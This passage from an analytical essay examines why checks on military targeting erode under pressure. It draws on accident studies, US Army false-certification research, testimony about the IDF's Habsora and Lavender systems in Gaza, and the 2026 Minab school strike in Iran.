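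People can approach that limit without noticing, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection and the loss of one has no immediate, visible effect. The safety of one person's shortcut depends on whether other people have kept up their own layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry accident at Zeebrugge, in Belgium. The people responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and the ship itself had each made decisions that seemed efficient locally. Together those decisions left the ferry liable to capsize, but nobody could see their combined effect. In his view, preventing the mistake that set off such an accident would probably just have delayed the accident until someone made another mistake.

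He also warned against reading too much into broken rules. People almost never follow instructions to the letter, and civil servants can stage a labor strike just by doing so. After any accident, an investigator can therefore find someone who broke a rule. The same is true of a bad military strike, so a skipped step in the target folder is weak evidence of what caused it, unless folders for sound strikes usually include that step.

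Rasmussen supported his model with several disasters, including the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Bhopal gas leak. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned the model into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift he had described. The simulation does not show how often real organizations behave this way.

### Officers who certify what they have not done

The most relevant evidence about signatures comes from *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras 2015), which describes US Army officers who routinely certified requirements they had not met. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, both retired Army officers working at the US Army War College, held discussions with captains, majors, Pentagon staff officers and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many of the officers first insisted that they had never made a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually began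 talking about "fudging" or "checking the box".

The Army's training requirements were impossible to meet in full. A 2002 study by Wong found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, so even a commander who wasted no time had to leave about a seventh of it undone. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks before deployment.

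Officers could seldom report incomplete training honestly. One said that a commander who truthfully reported 85 percent completion for a course would look like a failure beside others who had all reported 100 percent. Some squads had their smartest member take an online course nine times, once for each soldier. Wong and Gerras found that officers who had to vouch for so many things became "ethically numb" and came to treat a signature as a tool for getting through the bureaucracy. They recommended checking minor requirements by sampling or audit and requiring signatures only for important matters.

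The people who received the reports often knew they were inaccurate. One staff officer said that nobody believed the data, and another admitted sending inaccurate reports himself. This partly resembles the policy explanation, since headquarters keeps asking for a certification it knows is unreliable. But officers described a habit that suited both sides and that nobody in particular seemed to have decided on.

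Similar things happened in war zones, where units had to produce a slide presentation after every contact with the enemy. Some officers copied old presentations, and others did not report the contact. In the example closest to targeting, one officer said that some companies in his battalion had responded to rocket or mortar fire by firing back without an accurate location for the enemy, and that others in the battalion knew and said nothing. He added that the area was remote and there was little chance of hitting civilians. This is a single account, but it involves a rule about the use of force rather than a training course.

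Wong and Gerras spoke to "scores" of officers but did not give a number or estimate what share of officers behave this way. RallyPoint's *Army's paradox* reports that some readers agreed with the study while others felt it unfairly attacked the officer corps. The problem predates the training burden of the 2000s. A 1970 Army War College study found inaccurate reporting at every rank it sampled, and quoted a captain who blamed impossible demands and "statistical requirements".

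The officers did not treat all reports alike, which is a more serious limit on what this evidence shows about targeting. They were most willing to cheat on requirements they considered stupid. One said that when everyone understood the purpose of a report, such as a request to evacuate casualties, people sent it quickly and accurately. An officer who signs for training that never happened could still examine a target with great care, knowing that a mistake could kill someone. I expect the habit would spread first to the parts of a target folder that feel like paperwork. A box confirming that the intelligence is current might well be one of them, and it would have mattered most in the case of the four-year-old photograph.

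### From shuttles to targets

NASA could inspect every shuttle that came back, and it found an average of 143 dents in the tiles, so its engineers had to explain away plenty of evidence. A targeting cell may see only an overhead image of a collapsed building, which might not show whether it was a weapons store or a shop. Rasmussen observed, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Staff who never hear about their errors can easily believe they make none, without having to explain away any evidence. Rules would probably erode more easily under these conditions, though this is an inference from the accident studies, which did not test it.

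Known errors may also give a misleading picture. Five of the seven known foam losses from the ramp happened on Columbia's flights, which looked suspicious until the Board realized that Columbia had carried a suitable camera for longer than most of the other shuttles. Known strike errors may similarly cluster in places that journalists and investigators can reach, so a low count elsewhere could reflect either good checking or a lack of investigation.

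Rasmussen's work also suggests a remedy for this lack of feedback. He noted that organizations can count small, frequent accidents but have to rely on predictions for very rare disasters such as a nuclear meltdown. A force that carries out thousands of strikes is closer to the situation where counting is possible. It could investigate a random sample of its strikes on the ground, or interview witnesses where it has no access, and estimate how often it hits the wrong target.

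All the accident studies have a selection problem, because researchers chose the cases after something had gone wrong. Suppose 100 organizations work under heavy pressure and five of them have a disaster. Researchers who study only those five will find pressure in every case, but they won't learn about the other 95 or whether organizations under less pressure do any better. Safe outcomes are also hard to interpret. NASA came to accept foam damage as normal while the shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service after Challenger and the loss of Columbia. To learn how often pressure weakens checks, researchers would have to compare the checks themselves in organizations with and without pressure, whatever the outcome. Wong and Gerras did not start from a disaster, but they had no comparison group either.

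The people at risk also differ. NASA's managers were approving flights for colleagues and had good reason to want them back alive, whereas the people killed by a targeting cell's errors are usually strangers on the other side of a war. If normalization of deviance could occur at NASA despite concern for the crew, it could presumably occur in a targeting cell. But delaying a strike sometimes leads to deaths, which delaying a launch seldom does, so some haste in war has a justification that NASA's did not.

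Finally, relaxing a rule is not always deviance. If a commander orders a weaker check, the staff who comply are following the rules. The shuttle cases show that this distinction can be hard to draw. NASA's decisions to accept foam damage went through official boards, with minutes and signatures, and Vaughan titled one of her chapters on Challenger "Conformity and Tragedy". Accepting the foam damage was deviant because the boards approved one exception after another while the written requirement that the tank shed no debris never changed.

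It therefore matters whether a targeting cell's written standard changed or stayed in place while exceptions accumulated. Gaza and Minab may both be instances of normalization, but only to the extent that staff departed from a standard still in force.

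## What Israeli officers and officials have said about targeting in Gaza

Almost all the insiders who have described how Israel approved targets in Gaza have done so anonymously. Several intelligence officers told journalists that, early in the war that began on October 7, 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) let them approve some targets with almost no check. The IDF replies that its rules require an analyst to examine every target independently. Knowing whether the IDF lifted that requirement or officers ignored it would help decide between the policy explanation and the other two.

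### A directorate for producing targets

+972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published the first detailed account, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, in November 2023. It draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, as well as Palestinian testimony and official statements. It describes Habsora ("the Gospel"), software that combines intelligence data and recommends buildings to strike.

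According to the magazine's sources, the air force had run out of targets of military value in earlier fighting, after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014, because it was striking 100 to 200 a day. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, explains that the IDF created a targeting directorate in 2019 to build up a target bank in advance. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, praised the directorate in an interview a few months before the war. He said that it had hundreds of officers and soldiers and that it generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas in the past the army had sometimes created 50 a year.

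One of the magazine's sources, who had worked in the directorate, compared it to a factory. The source said staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and believed that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This is the most direct testimony that performance was measured by output, but it comes from one person, and the article does not say when that person served. The source also described a general impression and did not mention a fixed number, so any quota was implicit.

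Staff who produced 100 targets a day were not necessarily hasty. If 200 of the directorate's people worked on targets, each target would have received two person-days of work. But the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, roughly three times the rate in 2021. A former intelligence officer told the magazine that the emphasis was on quantity rather than quality, and that a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

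Some commanders had wanted output on this scale for years. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes a 2021 book in which Yossi Sariel, then the commander of the cyber-intelligence Unit 8200, imagined producing 80,000 targets before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it. Sariel wrote that a human would still decide whether to attack, but he described people as a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them, and he evidently saw the time they took to approve targets as a problem to solve.

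### The list called Lavender

In April 2024 the same two outlets reported on a second system, which marks people instead of buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to find people to kill. The Guardian's parallel report used the same sources, according to The Conversation, so it is not independent evidence. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' account.

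Before the war, an officer who wanted to approve the killing of someone at home had to gather evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas, find his address and confirm that he was there. This took a long time, but there were only a few dozen such targets. After October 7 the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be killed at home, whatever his rank. This made tens of thousands of people targets, and Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

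The officers said that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns what known militants have in common, such as patterns of communication, and looks for the same features in everyone else. Staff choose a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) also describes Lavender as rating people's suspected affiliation with armed groups. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts an officer when a marked person enters his family home.

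According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave sweeping permission to adopt the list. For suspected junior militants, officers no longer had to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. They only had to confirm that the person was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women.

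Much of the most specific testimony comes from a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. He said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". B. is also the one who described demands for more targets:

- Superiors constantly pressed the staff for more. "They really shouted at us," he said.
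- The staff quickly ran through the targets they had.
- On days without enough people above the threshold, they attacked at a lower one.

Staff can fill a quota by lowering the threshold for marking someone, which takes them further down the list. B. said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, but that the total depended on where the staff "set the bar". When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defense workers.

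If the 90 percent figure came from a sample of 300 people, its margin of error would be about three percentage points. But a sample taken at one threshold cannot establish accuracy at a lower one, where the evidence against each person is weaker. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which one source complained was vaguely defined and might include someone who had left the group or only helped it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

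Another officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. This made sense to him at the time, but he later thought it was a serious decision, and one the army had not reserved for senior officers.

### Twenty seconds

Sixty reviews of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. If B. worked a twelve-hour shift, he could have given each person 12 minutes. He may have had other duties, since the 20 seconds covered only one stage and someone still had to estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. But B. described the required check itself as short and said it saved a lot of time. He did not say that he was rushing through a longer one.

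The officer listened to find out whether the voice was male or female, and the limits of that test explain more of the missed errors than its length does. The check could catch a phone given to a wife, but B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, which the check could not detect. If six of the sixty people were wrong targets and all six were men, B. would have caught none of them, whether he listened for 20 seconds or 20 minutes. To catch them, he would have needed to check something else, such as who was using the phone that week, and to have the evidence to do so.

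But the army as a whole was short of time. Assuming an hour per person, which is probably less than the old procedure took, 100 officers working twelve-hour days would need about a month to review 37,000 people. At 20 seconds per person, they would need about two hours. A headquarters that wanted to strike so many people within weeks had to find many more reviewers, shorten the list or weaken the check. According to the officers, it weakened the check, so B. could have time to spare even though a shortage of time had shaped his task.

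One source defended the choice, arguing that verification was worth an officer's time for a senior commander, but that for a junior militant the army was willing to accept the software's margin of error and the resulting civilian deaths. Another said that the army treated mistakes statistically. Neither claimed to have believed that everyone on the list was a militant.

### The Israeli military's reply

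The fullest official answer is a public statement by the IDF (2024), which the military updated in October 2026. The IDF calls "completely false" the claims that Habsora and Lavender select targets autonomously and that it uses them in ways that break international law. It maintains that the systems are aids and that neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

According to the statement, Habsora suggests objects that may have a military connection. An analyst must then independently examine the suggestion, the sources behind it and any other relevant information. An authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. The rules require commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike and forbid them from approving strikes by category.

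The IDF describes Lavender as a database that organizes existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says the database is not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack, and that a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target. The IDF also argues that both tools make analysts more accurate by bringing the latest relevant information together. This is plausible, since an analyst who sees several sources side by side may notice an outdated address she would otherwise have missed.

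Some outside evidence supports parts of this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the officers' description with that of the legal scholar Tal Mimran, who says that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyze the recommendations more carefully in a "target room". He says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a target and send it back. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing a Washington Post investigation, likewise reports that an analyst vets Habsora's recommendations before a senior officer puts them in the target bank.

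Opinio Juris argues that the two sides largely agree on what the tools do. A careful analyst can use a database of suspected militants as a reference, while an officer who has permission can use it as a list of people to kill. "Database" and "kill list" could therefore both be fair descriptions of Lavender, depending on who was using it and when.

The officers and the IDF disagree about what the army required. The officers say that for suspected junior militants it required only a check that the person was male, while the IDF says that independent examination is compulsory. In its statement, the IDF explains the rules but doesn't say how long analysts spent on each target, how many targets they rejected, or whether any exception applied in October 2023. Its denial of autonomous selection also doesn't address the officers' main complaint, which was that people approved each target after a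 check that could not find most of the errors.

If the rule requiring independent examination applied throughout, as the IDF's defense holds, then there was no policy of adopting the list, and the officers' testimony is evidence that units ignored a standing rule during the heaviest bombing. The IDF could then say that leaders had not ordered a weak check, but it would have to explain why its own controls did not detect the violations.

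### Relaxed rules and an empty target bank

The New York Times published the largest investigation on December 26, 2024. According to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, the Times's reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources, more than 25 of whom had been involved in approving strikes. They also reviewed dozens of military documents, so the investigation relies less on memory than the earlier reports.

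The Times found that at 1 p.m. on October 7 the IDF's command gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of targets, including lower-ranking Hamas members, even if a strike endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier conflicts, most strikes had gone ahead only if officers expected no civilian casualties. Gulf Daily News explains that the order let officers strike rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbors, not just when they were alone outside.

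Such an order governs how much harm is acceptable, not whether the target is valid. An officer could establish beyond doubt that a man was a militant and then approve a strike that killed 20 of his neighbors. But the order also let people lower in the hierarchy approve strikes. A senior officer told the Times that this was because the IDF believed Israel faced an existential threat and had to carry out thousands of strikes in a short time, so senior command could not approve every one. Some of the urgency was real, because Hamas fighters were still inside Israel and the IDF feared that Hezbollah would invade from Lebanon.

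A second order, on October 8, allowed strikes that together endangered up to 500 civilians a day. The command removed that limit two days later. IDF sources described the limit as a precaution that restricted the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, suggested that mid-level officers might have understood it as a quota of permitted civilian deaths. Such a quota would still differ from a production quota because nobody had to reach it.

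The Times also reported that the IDF used up its prewar target bank within days and turned to what the newspaper called an unproven, AI-based system to find more. Officers sometimes bombed a target only hours after identifying it, and six of them said the databases contained outdated information. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* summarizes the Times's finding by saying that the IDF carried out strikes based on less intelligence than in previous conflicts.

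A few days later the Washington Post described the same shortage. According to the Jewish Press (2024), two people familiar with the operation said AI refilled the target bank quickly enough for the campaign to continue without interruption. A former military leader told the Post that image recognition could do a week's work in 30 minutes. The time saved could have let analysts spend longer checking each target, but according to Ynet, the Post's two sources said AI allowed the IDF to keep up a relentless pace of airstrikes.

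The Times reported that the IDF had ignored warnings from its own officers and from US officials about flaws in its methods. The Post, according to The Jerusalem Post, described a debate among senior officers over whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny. Some commanders worked hard to follow the protocols, but about a dozen of the Times's sources said that others had become much less strict. The IDF confirmed to the Times that the rules for approving strikes had changed after October 7 but said that its forces had consistently obeyed the law.

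### Pressure, trust in machines or policy

The table groups the main testimony by the explanation it fits best, based on the earlier tests of whether reviewers knew about the errors and whether an order removed the check.

| Testimony | Best fit | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the targeting directorate felt judged by their output | Pressure | One source, with no dates and no stated quota |
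| Superiors shouted for more targets, and staff lowered the threshold on slow days | Pressure | Commanders may have authorized the lower threshold |
| An officer added 1,200 people because attacks had slowed | Pressure, without an order | He may have known that his superiors would approve |
| The army let officers adopt the list despite a 10 percent error rate | Policy | It rests on the officers' word, and the IDF denies it |
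| Officers checked only that the person was male | Policy | B. also described a gradual loss of caution |
| B. trusted the software more than a grieving soldier | Automation bias, in part | He knew the error rate |
| The command raised the permitted civilian harm | Policy | It concerns the harm allowed, not the validity of the target |

Policy best explains the male-only check, provided the officers are telling the truth about the permission. They knew of the errors and say the army did too. But B. said the push for more targets was the reason for the automation. If so, leaders who wanted more targets removed the check that was slowing them down, and the demand for volume affected the reviewers mainly through the rules it led those leaders to set. Pressure and policy would then be parts of the same explanation.

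The actions of the officer who added 1,200 people are harder to explain by policy. Nobody had ordered him to add them or given him a number to meet. He noticed that the pace of attacks had fallen and saw it as his job to restore the pace. Staff who have internalized a quota in this way may keep meeting it without further pressure from headquarters.

B. also said that he and his colleagues checked the machine for mistakes at first, but "at some point" came to rely on it. That resembles the gradual drift described in the accident studies more than obedience to an order. The permission may have confirmed a habit that had already begun.

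Automation bias is the weakest of the three explanations here, because reviewers who know that one in ten of the people the system marks is a mistake do not trust it blindly. They may still have trusted it too much if they assumed it was still 90 percent accurate after they lowered the threshold. B. said that the system had "proven itself", but he was comparing it with soldiers who had just lost friends. The officers did not say how many errors people would have made with the same evidence, so it is unclear whether he was overconfident.

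There is little evidence of a penalty for delay. B. described shouting over too few targets, but he did not connect it with returning a particular one. Another officer, C., said that if an attack was called off, the staff did not care and moved straight to the next target, because 36,000 others were waiting. With so many in reserve, an officer could drop a doubtful name without reducing the number of strikes. But B. said that they finished their targets quickly. The two may have been talking about different weeks, or the shortage may have been of people the tracking system had found at home.

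The officers also disagree about timing. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs in case of war with Hezbollah. But the blanket permission to adopt Lavender's list reportedly came about two weeks into the war. Another source said that the tracking system did not take in everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. If E. is right, most of the strikes on junior militants took place before the permission, which can explain only a small part of them. Each officer saw only part of the system, so honest accounts could easily differ, but the disagreement affects any estimate of how much the permission changed.

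### Who spoke, and what they had just lived through

Samples of seven and six sources are small for an intelligence service of thousands, and officers who are troubled by what they did are probably more likely than others to contact a journalist. It is also not known how many sources the investigations share, so the four reports may not be independent confirmations.

Not all the sources were critics. One defended the reliance on Lavender, and B. praised its coldness. B. said he spoke partly because he had come to believe that the killing endangered Israelis in the long run. Anonymous officers have a motive to blame shouting superiors or a faulty machine for deaths they had a part in. The officer who volunteered his 1,200 additions implicated himself, which makes his testimony more credible. The IDF has a motive to minimize the problem, especially with a genocide case pending against Israel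 at the International Court of Justice.

Some evidence does not depend on the officers. The Times used data from a London-based conflict monitor. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes the data as 136 documented strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The data fit the testimony about relaxed limits on civilian harm, but they don't show how anyone checked the targets, because a thoroughly verified strike can kill just as many people.

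Grief and anger are the hardest factors to separate from the three explanations. All six of the Lavender sources said that the October 7 massacre had greatly influenced the rules on fire and civilian harm. B. recalled a vindictive atmosphere at first, and frustration that the army was not attacking enough. He said that everyone there had lost people, and that the machine "made it easier". Another officer, D., described hysteria in the professional ranks. An angry reviewer may care less about wrongly approving a target and so sign more readily, even if she has no quota and distrusts the software. The anger, the demand for strikes and the relaxed rules all began within hours of each other, so comparing the army before and after October 7 cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

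Two facts suggest that anger was not the whole cause. Before the massacre, Kochavi had already praised the directorate's daily output, and Sariel had imagined 1,500 new targets a day. In November 2023, the IDF also began bombing less to conserve munitions, and it halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in low-priority strikes. Practice seems to have changed when the supply of bombs and the orders did, although anger had presumably not fallen as sharply within a month. One would expect this if institutional decisions had an effect of their own.

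### What the records could settle

Ari Tatarka, who edits a newsletter on Israeli affairs, argues in a blog post that nobody can assess the real use of Lavender until more details are published. He is right that testimony cannot settle the question, but the records needed are fairly ordinary. The most important would be the permission to adopt Lavender's list, if it exists in writing, and the intelligence directorate's procedures in force on the day it was given. Together, these would show whether the army suspended independent examination for junior militants or staff disregarded a rule still in force.

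If the IDF kept software logs, they could show how long each officer had a file open, whether he looked at the underlying intelligence and how often he sent a target back. They might also record every change to the threshold, which investigators could compare with the number of targets left each morning and with messages from headquarters. B.'s account of pressure would be hard to dispute if the threshold fell whenever targets ran low, but policy would be the better explanation if it fell only after written instructions to accept more risk. To test for automation bias, investigators could check whether the same officers spent longer on people a colleague had nominated than on people Lavender had marked.

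## What is known about the Minab school strike and US targeting in Iran

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. American targeting data still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. Because the school was a fixed site, staff could have corrected the entry at any time in the ten years before the war.

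The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and most of the evidence about the strike's approval comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg's fullest account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, draws on people directly involved in the internal inquiry. They blame an accumulation of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision.

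### How the school stayed in the database

The table combines satellite images that Bloomberg described with others from The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* and from Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of a CNN report. The information about the analyst comes from an earlier Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

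| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The base and the future school shared one compound | Sofokleous10 |
| 2015–2016 | A wall and separate entrances divided the school from the base | The Washington Post |
| 2017–2018 | A play area, painted walls and a soccer pitch became visible | The Washington Post, Los Angeles Times |
| 2019 | An analyst noted changes at the site in a separate digital tool | Los Angeles Times |
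| After 2019 | Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the database | Los Angeles Times |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people were apparently playing in the schoolyard | Sofokleous10 |

The analyst's tool had no link to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark on to commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

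Every target in the database has an agency responsible for keeping it current. One of The Washington Post's sources thought the agency responsible for the school was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. If people who know the process cannot say which, each office could easily have assumed that the other was keeping the school's entry current.

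A former senior defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that analysts may not look at a target again until someone considers striking it. Analysts did review the Minab school several times, and Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter that the military had kept revalidating it as a legitimate target. Kaine (2026) also asked what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts. Nobody was demanding an opening assault during most of the years when these reviews took place, so the rush before the war cannot explain why the earlier ones failed, but a chronic shortage of staff might. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the military's Maven program, described targeting as a moribund career field and recalled that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it.

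The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The school had got its own entrances some three years earlier, so even the old imagery should have shown a walled-off building with a place to play. The age of the imagery may therefore matter less than it seems, since staff may have had an adequate photograph but trusted an outdated label.

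### The demand for targets

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond. Officials told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalize targets. One person told The Washington Post that planners also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, but it is not clear whether the school was among them.

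CNN reported on the same pressure in July. Its three sources said Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Short of time, analysts first updated the intelligence on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened US forces. They left fixed sites largely unverified, as *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) also relates from CNN, and much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old.

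Analysts can check a building a month before a strike and the result will usually still be correct, but they have to find a missile launcher again shortly before the strike. Although it makes sense to worry most about launchers, with enough notice analysts could have checked the buildings first.

The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list of targets, but fixed sites were low on the list of entries to update. The Minab site was therefore attacked on the first day without being checked beforehand.

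Both databases, MIDB and MARS, carried notices that information about Iranian targets had to be updated before use, and a senior officer had to approve such a site before it could join the strike list. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and Common Dreams summarizes the motive as not wanting to delay the target lists significantly.

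If these sources are right, the approval was nominal because a senior person, prompted by the system to take responsibility for old data, approved the target without the update requested in the notice. Automation bias is a poor explanation, because the software warned against relying on the entry, and a commander who trusted the software too much would have heeded the warning.

Choosing between pressure and policy as explanations is harder. The commanders were under pressure from the Pentagon, but they were senior enough to resist some of it, and they knowingly accepted the risk of using old data. No published account suggests that they knew the building was a school. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators noted that commanders had reportedly ignored the warnings for expediency even though the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The deadline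 came from Washington rather than from any imminent threat at the building in Minab.

None of these accounts mentions staff having to deliver a fixed number of targets, so they are evidence of tempo pressure but only weak evidence of a production quota. The figure of 1,000 is the number of targets the military hit, rather than a number anyone ordered. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a later White House tally of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". But Feldstein was speaking from outside the military, and leaders can boast about a total in public without judging their analysts by it.

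### From hours to minutes with Maven

Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which includes judging how well each one fits the operation's objectives. Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry.

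Deciding whether a naval base fits an objective is a different task from checking whether the building is still a naval base, so doing the first faster need not make the second worse. But staff who spend hours with a list have more chances to notice something odd, and staff apparently used the time they saved to produce a longer list.

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the artificial intelligence in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they did. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Since the strike, the company has added a function that looks for such problems, which suggests that Maven either lacked the function that personnel expected or had one that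 did not work well enough.

This is the best evidence of automation bias in the Minab case, but it is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders received warnings and ignored them. Both could be true of different people. A commander may have overridden the warning in the database, and staff working in Maven may then have seen an ordinary entry and assumed that somebody had cleared it. Whether the warnings carried over into Maven is unknown. If they did not, the commanders' haste would have combined with the staff's trust in the software, because the staff would not have seen that a warning had been overridden.

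According to Klare, other officials told The New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have resulted from new technology and attributed it to "human error in wartime". A former senior defense official warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven was involved, because the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. He said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

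"Human error" is compatible with the other explanations, since it covers both a tired analyst who fails to update an entry and a commander who overrides a warning to meet a deadline. The sources may also have had reasons to emphasize different errors. Someone from the DIA, which supplied the outdated data, might stress the ignored warnings, and someone from Central Command might stress the data or the software. The journalists do not identify their sources closely enough for readers to take this into account.

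### The morning of the strike

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father of two pupils, told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. His sons, aged 7 and 8, were killed. He spoke in the presence of a local media organization with government ties. His timing does not match the governor's, but satellite images and video support the basic sequence.

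Counts of the dead also differ. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Iranian daily Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, citing the Fars news agency, gives 168 as the total, including about 120 pupils. The appearance of 168 in both counts suggests that someone mistook the total for the number of children, or the reverse. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

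Bloomberg's figures changed between its two stories, from an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all to at least 123 children and more than 150 people. The Associated Press counted more than 100 schoolchildren, using names and ages that researchers had gathered, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The figure of about 120 children is more credible than 168 because both American and Iranian sources give it.

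### Would the strike have happened anyway?

If the database had described the building as a school, staff would almost certainly not have chosen it. A missile aimed at the base might still have gone astray, but The New York Times (2026) reports that Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from the outdated DIA data, so the missiles seem to have hit what they were aimed at. If the tool had been connected and the analyst's remark had reached the database in 2019, someone would probably have removed the school or at least asked about it.

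The strike therefore probably would not have happened without the stale entry, but staff could still have caught it before February 28. Extra time alone might not have helped, because earlier reviewers presumably had more of it and still left the entry unchanged. A review based on a recent image would probably have caught the error, because the image from December 2025 showed people in the yard. If commanders had enforced the database notices, which called for updated information, someone should have looked at recent evidence, and the strike would probably not have happened. Much of the case for tempo pressure depends on whether CNN is right that commanders set the notices aside to save time.

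If most of the first day's targets carried a warning, however, commanders could not have used the warnings to tell which entries were wrong. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets had a warning and that each took two hours to recheck. The 1,200 hours of work would take 50 analysts two twelve-hour days. These figures are invented and leave out the time needed to obtain new images, but they suggest that a command with weeks to prepare could have done the work, while one that started the night before could not. Commanders who could not finish in time could also have left the unchecked buildings for later in the war, although some real military sites would then have survived the first day.

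The strike could easily have happened without Maven. The outdated classification existed before Maven used it, and the people who reviewed the building had also missed the school. Without Maven, the military might not have been able to prepare so many targets so quickly. A shorter list might have left Minab out, though this is less likely because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff might also have looked for stale data themselves if they had not expected the software to catch it, but they were already short of time and might not have.

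The cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm are harder to judge. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for this work, cutting several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team fell from 10 people to 1. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because leaders had decided not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

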